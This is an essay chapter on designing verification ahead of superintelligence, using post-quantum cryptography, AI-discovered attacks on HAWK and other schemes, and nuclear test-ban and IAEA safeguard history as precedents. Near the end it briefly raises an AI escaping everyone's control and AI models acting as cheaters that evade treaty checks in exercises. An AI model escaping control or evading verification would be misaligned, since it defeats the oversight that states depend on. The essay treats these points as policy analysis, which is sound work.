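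## Cryptography designed before the attacker exists

A digital signature is the usual way to tie a number to a particular machine. The machine holds a secret key and uses it to compute a tag for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the tag, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. An inspector abroad could then tell that a reading came from the sensor she sealed. Unlike the sum-check protocol, a signature protects only against opponents who cannot solve a particular mathematical problem.

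Cryptographers have spent years designing cryptographic tools to withstand an attacker who does not exist yet, one with a large quantum computer. That makes their work the closest precedent for designing verification ahead of superintelligence. AI systems have been testing that work since July 2026.

### Hardness assumptions

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second. No existing computer can recover the primes from their product using published methods, and RSA, a 1977 system for encryption and signatures, relies on this. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the central question of theoretical computer science, so cryptographers instead assume that the problem is hard, which is called a hardness assumption.

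The evidence for an assumption is mostly a record of failed attacks. Cryptographers also use reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could solve problem A quickly could also solve problem B quickly. If many people have failed at B, a reduction makes A look hard. Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits, where 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than all the world's computers could carry out. Better attacks can break an assumption completely or weaken it a few bits at a time.

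### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Factoring 21 shows how the method works:

1. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. This gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, after which the sequence repeats. Its period is 6.
2. Halve the period and take the third power, which is 8. Since 8² leaves a remainder of 1, the number 8² − 1 = (8 − 1)(8 + 1) = 7 × 9 must be a multiple of 21.
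3. Look for factors that 21 shares with 7 and with 9. They are 7 and 3.

If the period is odd, or the last step yields nothing, the attacker starts again with another number. An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which for a 600-digit number may be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer can hold a combination of a vast range of powers at once, but reading it out directly would give only one of them at random. Shor's method first applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most possible readings cancel out and leaves those that reveal the period. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits, so longer keys give little protection. A variant breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures most other signatures on the internet.

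Designers learned from Shor's result to avoid any problem that someone could solve by finding a hidden period. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching through N possibilities in about √N steps, and others proved that no quantum method of blind search does much better. Doubling the length of a secret key is therefore enough to offset the speedup, so designers could keep ciphers that rely on such keys.

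The American standards agency NIST could thus describe the attacker in some detail when it asked for replacements in 2016. It suggested how many quantum operations in a row designers should allow for. The figures ranged from 2⁴⁰, roughly what foreseeable machines might manage in a year, to 2⁹⁶, an estimate for a computer built at the scale of atoms and running for a thousand years.

### From the 2016 call to the rollout

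Researchers submitted 82 proposals by the end of 2017, and NIST accepted 69 for public attack. It picked four winners in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Of these, ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA also produces signatures but relies only on hash functions, the scrambling routines behind commitments. NIST has since chosen a scheme based on error-correcting codes as a backup for ML-KEM, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) notes.

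A large quantum computer is still some way off, but the rollout had to start early because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once the machine exists. By December 2026, ML-KEM protected about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Governments are moving more slowly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a June order that gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to move their most valuable systems. Mondaq gives 2035 as the last year in which any federal system may use the vulnerable algorithms. If agencies keep to that date, they will finish 19 years after the call and 41 years after Shor's discovery.

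### SIKE and HAWK

NIST's description of the attacker covered future machines in detail but left out future mathematics. In July 2022 the agency kept a scheme called SIKE in the competition as a possible alternative to ML-KEM. SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a path between two elliptic curves through a huge network of related curves, an idea that cryptographers had studied for eleven years. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it without a quantum computer or AI. They used a theorem from 1997 to find a user's secret path from extra information that SIKE required users to publish about it. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

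HAWK, a signature scheme, failed four years later, though less completely. Its designers, among them Léo Ducas, wanted to explore a new direction in lattice cryptography. They hid a very regular lattice behind a secret transformation that a forger would have to undo. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK among the nine schemes still in the running after 18 months of evaluation. By July 2026 it had been through two years of expert review.

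On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing at list prices. Two copies of the model working together came up with the key idea, which one of them had earlier dismissed as infeasible.

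The idea was to use a symmetry that nobody had used before. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a symmetry of this kind would make HAWK much weaker, but they hadn't found one that an attacker could use. The new symmetry lets an attacker work in a lattice of about half the size, so Anthropic describes HAWK's effective key strength as cut in half. The exponent in the estimated work fell by somewhat less than half. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) lowers the estimate from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the smaller version meant for real use, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the larger. Both are still impractical to attack. The estimate for a third version, which the designers had published as a target for codebreakers, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attacking this version takes under four hours on one large server.

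HAWK's team withdrew it about 17 hours after the public announcement (Qtonic Quantum, 2026), though Anthropic had told them in June. They confirmed the result and said that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the key size, would make HAWK uncompetitive, since its main attraction was efficiency. No one had deployed HAWK, so no user had to change anything.

Ducas doesn't think the episode shows AI outclassing cryptographers. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) agrees that the attack needed no new mathematics and only applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. I'm hesitant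 to take comfort from this, because Scher and Thiergart's first premise concerned the number of capable attackers, and here a non-specialist with $100,000 did work that the field's experts had not finished in two years.

Ciphers in which both sides share one secret key seem safer than public-key schemes. Anthropic also had its model attack AES, the most widely used of these ciphers. The model sped up the best known attack on a weakened version, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need to see 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which is infeasible. Cryptography Engineering attributes the difference to design. A public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and people have found only a handful of these. A shared-key cipher needs no shortcut, so its designers can make it as messy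 as they like. Hash functions are similarly messy, which is good news for the commitments that many verification proposals use.

### The assumptions that fell in the autumn

In October 2026, two of the best-known assumptions in theoretical computer science turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the obvious methods take about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the obvious methods take about n³ steps for n points. After decades without a real improvement, researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified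 and strengthened it.

These gains are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the better exponent saves less than 2% of the steps. To halve the work, the list would need about 2¹²⁵⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method also has so much fixed overhead that it would be slower than the textbook method on any real input.

No deployed cryptography relies on either assumption. Internet security requires attackers to do astronomically more work than users, and a problem that takes n² steps is far too easy for that. *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (Alman, Huang and Yeo, 2025) describes some theorists' hope that such problems might support schemes where attackers do only modestly more work than users, even if every current cryptographic assumption proved false. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would hardly narrow that gap.

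The refutation matters more for what it shows about reductions as evidence of hardness. Both problems reduce to a third, about triangles in networks, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams say many had come to regard as among the most reliably hard in their field. Researchers had taken those reductions as support for its hardness. When a fast method for a version of the triangle problem appeared, the same reductions gave fast methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of other problems. A designer can use reductions to learn which assumptions would fail together, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those assumptions will fail.

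Alman and Vassilevska Williams thought problems about satisfying logical formulas might require other techniques. By the end of November, OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the basic version of these problems takes exponential time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a new panel of outside cryptographers, mentions that others had already used this result to slightly speed up attacks on some lattices.

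The panel mainly examined a result closer to the standards themselves, a quantum attack that an unreleased version of Claude had found on structured lattices. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use this kind of lattice because its regularity saves space and time. The attack is a major advance in theory because the number of operations it needs grows far more slowly than anyone expected as each structured component gets larger. But the standards fix that size at 256 and add more components for greater strength. The panel estimates that attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes the attack much less practical than older ones that are already infeasible. It expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will ever matter in practice. Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

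On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the internet cryptography that the new standards are meant to replace. These flaws lie in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had expected to take several more years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*, points out that the companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost, or whether it needs a quantum computer.

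### Replacing an algorithm in time

If designers can't tell which assumption will fail, they can at least make each one easy to replace. Cryptographers call this agility, which NIST's current guidance describes as the ability to change algorithms in protocols, software, hardware and infrastructure while keeping everything running. NIST advises organisations to keep an inventory of where they use cryptography, put it behind a standard interface so that programmers can change algorithms without rewriting other code, and label each message with the algorithm that protects it.

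In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's priority civilian systems to the new standards would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. The new signatures also take up more space, which small devices may not have. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 and an SLH-DSA signature at least 7,856. ExecutiveGov reports that the Federal Aviation Administration wants agile cryptography for air traffic control, but old equipment makes this difficult. A system that accepts several algorithms also lets an attacker try to trick both ends into using the weakest one, so operators have to disable the old algorithms.

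CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. Many browsers already run ML-KEM together with an older elliptic-curve method, and an eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. This works better than the two Lean checkers that accepted the same false proof, because the two encryption methods rely on unrelated problems. An adversary who is very good at mathematics in general might still solve both.

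Switching algorithms can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded, and it helps only if defenders learn about a break. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack, but a state that found one while cheating on a treaty would keep it secret. Public claims can also mislead. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose earlier work inspired Shor's algorithm, announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Other researchers published a refutation nine days later, and Simon was still revising his paper in October. A regime would waste a great deal of money if it switched algorithms after every such claim, but it might switch too late if it waited for certainty.

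The mechanism for installing updates needs protection of its own. If devices accept any software with a valid signature, someone who breaks the signature scheme can send them malicious software disguised as a repair. Designers can reduce this risk by signing updates with a scheme based only on hash functions, such as SLH-DSA, although its signatures are longer.

Agility also raises a problem of trust between rival states. NIST withdrew a standard random-number generator in 2014, after reports that American intelligence had planted a weakness in it. A state that receives an urgent request from its rival to install a new algorithm would have reason to suspect the same. The parties could agree on spare algorithms when they sign the treaty and have experts on both sides spend years trying to break them, so that a replacement is ready before anyone needs it.

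### Security without an assumption

Some methods need no hardness assumption. The oldest is the one-time pad. Two people share a long string of random letters, called the pad, and the sender shifts each letter of the message by the corresponding letter of the pad. For every possible message of that length, some pad would have produced the text that an eavesdropper sees, and all pads are equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns only the length, however intelligent she is and whatever computer she owns. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that this guarantee requires a key at least as long as everything it protects. The guarantee also fails if users reuse a pad. The Soviet Union duplicated some of its pads during the Second World War, which let Western codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

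Authentication is much less demanding. Around 1980, Mark Wegman and Larry Carter showed how two parties with a shared key can detect alterations to a message, whatever the forger's computing power. A small version uses arithmetic modulo 97, as the sum-check example did. The sender and receiver share two secret numbers, r = 5 and s = 7. To send the message 20, the sender computes the tag 5·20 + 7 = 107, which is 10 modulo 97. A forger who sees the message and its tag and wants to change the 20 to 21 needs the new tag, 10 + r. But for every possible r, exactly one s would have produced the tag she saw, so she has learned nothing about r and has a 1 in 97 chance of guessing the new tag.

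A practical version replaces 97 with a prime such as 2¹²⁷ − 1 and splits long messages into blocks. Each attempt to forge a 15-kilobyte message then succeeds with probability below one in 10³⁵. The parties can reuse r but need a fresh s for every message, which uses up 16 bytes of key. A sensor that sends one reading every second for ten years would need about 5 gigabytes of key, which fits on a cheap memory card. Encrypting a gigabyte of data every day with a one-time pad over the same period would take 3,650 gigabytes of key, which still fits on one hard drive.

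The internet cannot rely on pre-shared keys, because strangers who have never met need to communicate and someone has to deliver every key by hand. The trend in national security is also away from them. Intelligence Community News' *Transitioning to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the end of 2030 as the date when some American systems must stop relying on pre-shared keys for quantum resistance, unless the keys come through the National Security Agency's system. Pre-shared keys would be easier to use for a treaty, which might cover a few hundred sites, because inspectors could bring new keys on visits they already make.

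With shared keys, unlike signatures, either party can compute a valid tag, so an accused state could claim that the inspectors invented the incriminating reading, and an outside judge couldn't tell who was lying. The guarantee also covers only the mathematics, so anyone who opens the sensor and copies the key can forge any reading.

### Known and unknown attackers

Post-quantum cryptography shows that people can prepare for an attacker decades ahead if they know what the attacker will be able to do. It is a limited precedent for superintelligence, which would bring better mathematics, as the attackers of SIKE and HAWK did using ordinary computers. NIST could cap the number of quantum operations because physics limits them, but nobody knows how to set a similar limit on the theorems an opponent might discover. This supports reading "futile" to mean that the task cannot be specified today,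 at least for any check that depends on public-key cryptography.

Yet the early start helped against an attacker that nobody had planned for. When AI models found weaknesses in today's cryptography, tested replacements were already available, and many browsers were using one of them. If NIST had decided in 2016 to wait until a dangerous quantum computer existed, the laboratories would have had no standard to recommend when they reported the weaknesses in December 2026. This was partly luck, since the new standards might have shared the same weaknesses, but NIST had improved the odds by asking for schemes based on different mathematics and giving people years to attack them.

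Some cryptography would survive even a very bad outcome. Cryptography Engineering mentions a possible world, which theorists call Minicrypt, where every public-key encryption scheme fails but hash functions and shared-key ciphers still work. Inspectors there could still use hash-based signatures, but they would have to carry encryption keys by hand. If the hash functions failed too, they would still have one-time pads and Wegman and Carter's authentication tags. A treaty could require each sensor to hold key material for these pads and tags in reserve from the day it is installed. This would add the price of a memory card, and nobody would have to predict what a superintelligent codebreaker could do.

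## Nuclear verification built before and after its treaties

People who design checks for a treaty need the consent of the states to be checked, whereas cryptographers could publish a new standard and leave each user to adopt it. Getting that consent can take a long time, as it did in nuclear arms control. Scientists learned to detect secret bomb tests decades before governments agreed on a treaty to ban all tests, while the inspectors who monitor civilian nuclear plants changed their methods only after Iraq had deceived them.

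### One explosion to learn from

In the 1950s, fallout from bomb tests alarmed people around the world, and the United States and the Soviet Union began to discuss banning tests. Tests in the air or the sea are hard to hide because they scatter radioactive debris and send out sound waves. A test deep underground can trap its debris, leaving only the seismic waves it sends through rock. About ten earthquakes a day make seismic waves as strong as those from a small nuclear bomb. A verifier therefore has to detect each tremor, work out where it came from and decide whether a bomb caused it.

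In July 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how a monitoring system could do this. This Conference of Experts had records of only one fully contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada called Rainier, according to Richards and Zavales's *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

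The experts accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. Western delegates pointed out that switching a few wires in a seismograph would make an explosion look like an earthquake, and refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

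The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 posts would be needed to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was meant to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events the network could not identify, which meant 20 visits a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The delegates did not agree on whether a state could veto a visit.

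This technical agreement soon broke down. The United States held more underground tests that October, and in January its negotiators announced that the network's threshold would be nearer 20 kilotons than five. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* shows that when the scientists met again in late 1959, they split along national lines over how to interpret the same records. Each additional unit of seismic magnitude means waves ten times larger. The Americans calculated that a one-kiloton explosion would register 3.65, and the Soviets put it at 4.2. The American figure implied that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least that strong, while the Soviet estimate was 3,000.

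Later measurements gave a magnitude of about 3.9 for a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada, between the two estimates. The same explosion would register about 4.45 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock transmits the waves better. Both delegations had used Nevada data, so neither formula showed how easy a Soviet test would be to detect.

American scientists also had a theory about how to cheat. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would produce seismic waves up to 300 times weaker. Latter opposed a test ban and Hans Bethe supported one, but they presented the theory to the Soviet delegation together. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned to learn that Americans thought them capable of cheating on that scale. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. In 1966 the United States tested the idea with a small nuclear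 explosion in a salt cavity, and the waves shrank about seventyfold. The method worked but was hard to carry out. An earlier plan to prepare a cavity for only a 100-ton explosion had exceeded its $3.2 million budget before construction began, and a cheater would also have to hide the digging.

### Three inspections or seven

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that by early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the United States wanted seven. These figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it feared, not a seismologist's calculations. That summer the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. It didn't cover underground tests and had no verification provisions. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 nuclear tests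 underground.

Those tests gave seismologists the data that the Geneva experts had lacked. The American government, which had spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology, increased this many times over and set up about 125 standard stations around the world. Researchers found that background noise often made it impossible to read the direction of the first movement. They also found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions, by comparing the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. For interior waves of the same strength, earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. In Nevada the difference averaged 0.8 magnitude units, or a factor of about six. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963.

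| Quantity | Estimate in 1959–60 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that the Geneva network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Explosion that produces magnitude 4.75 at the main Soviet site | about 19 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that look like a five-kiloton explosion | 100 to 500 | about zero |

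The middle column gives estimates by the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney, all of which made verification look harder than it was. Richards and Zavales calculate that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have performed about ten times better than the United States was asking for.

This should make people cautious about calling verification futile based on very little data. But the seismologists were lucky to be able to correct their mistakes by observing hundreds of the nuclear tests that a treaty would have banned, carried out by countries that mostly weren't hiding them. They had far less practice against a state that was trying to deceive them.

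### Rehearsals before the treaty

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for sharing seismic data. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, and they unanimously adopted the report that their chairman sent to the Conference on Disarmament (1984). In late 1984 they held a two-month trial in which 37 countries exchanged simple readings, such as the arrival times of seismic waves.

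Meanwhile the superpowers were quarrelling over another treaty, which they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The American government accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. A large part of the problem was the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where a test produced a larger seismic magnitude than a test of the same size in Nevada. By the later formulas for the two sites, a permitted 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan produces magnitude 6.1, which the Nevada formula converts to about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

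In 1988 the two governments settled the matter by measuring explosions together. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in September. They recorded the seismic waves and also lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. This Joint Verification Experiment gave each side a known explosion against which to calibrate its distant seismographs. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty finally entered into force that December. Private scientists had helped make this cooperation possible in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, persuaded the Soviet Academy of Sciences to let it set up seismographs near the Kazakh site.

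The Geneva group's next trial ran for 42 days in 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) was pleased with the communications but described plenty of faults:

- About 20% of the detections arrived after the deadline.
- Analysts could not match more than half of the detections to any event.
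- All four data centres had reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins.
- Half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up quarry blasts there and had little coverage of Africa and South America.

The group replaced the four centres with one for its last trial, which began at full scale on 1 January 1995 and involved 60 countries, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). By then governments were negotiating a complete test ban, and they could take over a system that already worked.

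The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, a total that happens to match the plan of the late 1950s. The primary stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, equivalent to an explosion of far less than a kiloton in hard rock. Another 151 stations monitor sound in the air and the sea or sample the air for radioactive material. By June 2023, the organisation preparing for the treaty had installed 300 of the 321 stations (CTBTO, 2023). In October 2006, while the network was still incomplete, more than twenty stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, which released less than a kiloton.

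Yet the treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Until they do, no one can use it to demand an on-site inspection. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* reports that the negotiators worked by consensus, which allowed a single state to block the text, and that it survived only because Australia took it straight to the United Nations General Assembly.

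The early work settled how many stations a network needs, which waves to record and how to share the data, but it left the hardest judgment to governments. As late as 1991, the Group of Scientific Experts had not considered how to tell explosions from earthquakes. Under the treaty, each state examines the data and decides for itself whether another has cheated.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

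In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI researchers who draw on nuclear precedents often fail to distinguish two kinds of verification. Test-ban monitoring helps states check an agreement with each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks within a single state that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian.

The agency's inspections, called safeguards, became widespread after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count and measure it to check that none is missing. They aim to notice in good time if a state diverts roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Although the agreements formally covered all of a state's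 nuclear material, inspectors made routine visits only to agreed points in the plants it had declared.

Iraq had signed the treaty, and inspectors visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Its main method used calutrons, machines with huge magnets that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and later made much of the design public. Western experts considered the method obsolete, so hardly anyone was looking for it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize the enriched reactor fuel that inspectors monitored and turn it into a bomb before anyone could stop it, but inspectors found nothing missing when they returned that November.

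The secret programme was discovered only because Iraq lost a war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors wherever they wanted to go. In June the inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September they found records of the weapons programme, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to get the papers back. The plan to seize the reactor fuel emerged in 1995, after one of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law defected.

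In the same way, undeclared chips could fool an inspector who audits chip-hours. She could also miss a training method that everybody had stopped worrying about. A cheater whose priorities differ from those of the people who designed the check could exploit that blind spot without superintelligence.

### The repair and who could refuse it

The agency already had a legal right to demand "special inspections" at undeclared places, but it had not used it against a suspected secret programme. In 1992 its governing board confirmed this right. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

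That year the agency also began a wider reform, which it named "93+2" because it planned to finish in two years. The reform took four. In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its original one. Under the protocol, a state has to describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, where tiny particles may reveal past enrichment. The state may cover equipment or restrict routes to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

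All of this depends on states' consent. Australia was the first country to bring a protocol into force, in December 1997. Members of the European Union followed in 2004 and the United States in 2009, 18 years after the discovery in Iraq. More than 140 states have now accepted one. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times when its relations with the West worsened.

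The American version also lets the United States exclude any place it connects with national security. This was tolerable because safeguards exist mainly to check states without nuclear weapons. An agreement on frontier AI would mostly have to check the strongest powers, which are best able to insist on such an exception.

### Access, secrets and politics

Panda and McKeon conclude that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. They advise AI researchers to do the technical work now, even if a deal looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between experts. The history of the Group of Scientific Experts supports this advice, since the group had a system ready when an agreement became politically possible. But that history also shows how long preparation can sit unused, and a design for checking AI would become outdated much sooner than a seismograph.

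They also warn against worst-case thinking. The more a technology could destroy, the harder it is for a government to dismiss any frightening possibility, and they give rogue superintelligence as an example. Scher and Thiergart's appendix reasons from something like the worst case. Such reasoning can mislead. Opponents of a test ban treated Latter's cavity, a difficult and expensive trick, as though any state could use it at will. Engineers later measured how well the cavity worked, but no one can yet do that for the attacks in the appendix. The cavity is therefore a reason to test alarming claims where possible, but not to assume they are wrong.

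In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a different explanation for why arms control so often fails. They argue that a state must reveal enough to prove its compliance but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it, and sometimes no level of access satisfies both conditions. One of their cases is Iraq, which gave up most of its banned weapons after the Gulf War but continued to obstruct inspectors. Iraq had some reason to suspect that inspections were being used for spying. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

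Daley builds on this work in his three warnings about AI. His test case is an agreement that would require China and the United States to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and when they are busy. Those answers also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work.

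He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. An AI that combines a series of harmless-looking totals with satellite images and job advertisements might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected state also has to worry about future AI, since its rival can keep the data. Daley also argues that politicians decide how much verification is enough, and that opponents of a deal can always point to one more way to cheat. These problems make each other worse, because a state that fears spying gives less access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the state fear spying even more.

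The test-ban talks fit this account well, but Daley says little about how better instruments outside the Soviet Union reduced the need for access inside it. American negotiators went from demanding about twenty inspections a year in 1960 to seven in 1963, partly because research had shown that far fewer Soviet earthquakes would need explaining. Outside instruments help much less with AI, because satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

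Daley's own remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates evidence of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what left the building. Zero-knowledge proofs do this for claims about computation, though they can't limit what spies learn elsewhere. Daley says it is conjecture whether anyone could achieve filterability for a whole regime against a hostile state.

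The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, over which states compete by acquiring chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to copying missile treaties, but a weaker one to copying nuclear safeguards, which have tracked nuclear material used in a large civilian industry for half a century.

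### When the cheater improves too

The nuclear histories have a more serious limitation as precedents for superintelligence, because the physics of underground tests stayed the same. Granite in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves in 1996 just as it had in 1961, so each discovery remained useful as detectors and methods of analysis improved. Cheaters could invent new tricks, but they still had to excavate a cavity and dispose of the rock.

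Some of AI verification is like this. Chips use power and give off heat no matter who programs them, so early measurements of power and heat should remain useful. But a dangerous model requires less computing as algorithms improve. At the recent rate of threefold a year, a job that needs 10,000 chips would need only about 14 after six years, the time between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can already change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules.

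The institutions that would write those rules have also weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Group of Scientific Experts took twenty years to do its work, even with the support of a functioning disarmament conference.

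Safeguards recovered from their failure in Iraq under favourable conditions. A war exposed the deception before Iraq had a bomb, and the agency then had years to persuade states one at a time. Even a complete failure would not have ended the system. North Korea did build a bomb, and inspectors still work in most other countries. A regime for AI might survive a state secretly training a somewhat better model than its rivals, but it might not survive a state using a superintelligence to gain lasting dominance, or an AI escaping everyone's control, because nobody would then be in a position to repair it. Daley adds that if inspectors discover a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

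Designers can also learn from trial runs. In the 1991 trial, data arrived late and analysts disagreed even though no one had cheated, and the designers fixed much of this before a treaty depended on it. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, in short cycles, with independent teams that try to evade the checks. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests building a first, incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. North Korea's refusal in 1993 is a reason to use such authority routinely, including on friendly states, so that the first demand for access does not seem like an accusation.

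An AI model could play the cheater in these exercises, much as Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK before anyone relied on it. The testers could repeat the exercises with each new generation of models. But they could test only against the best AI that the parties were willing to use, and a state with a stronger, secret model would have good reason to withhold it.

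## Checks built into AI hardware

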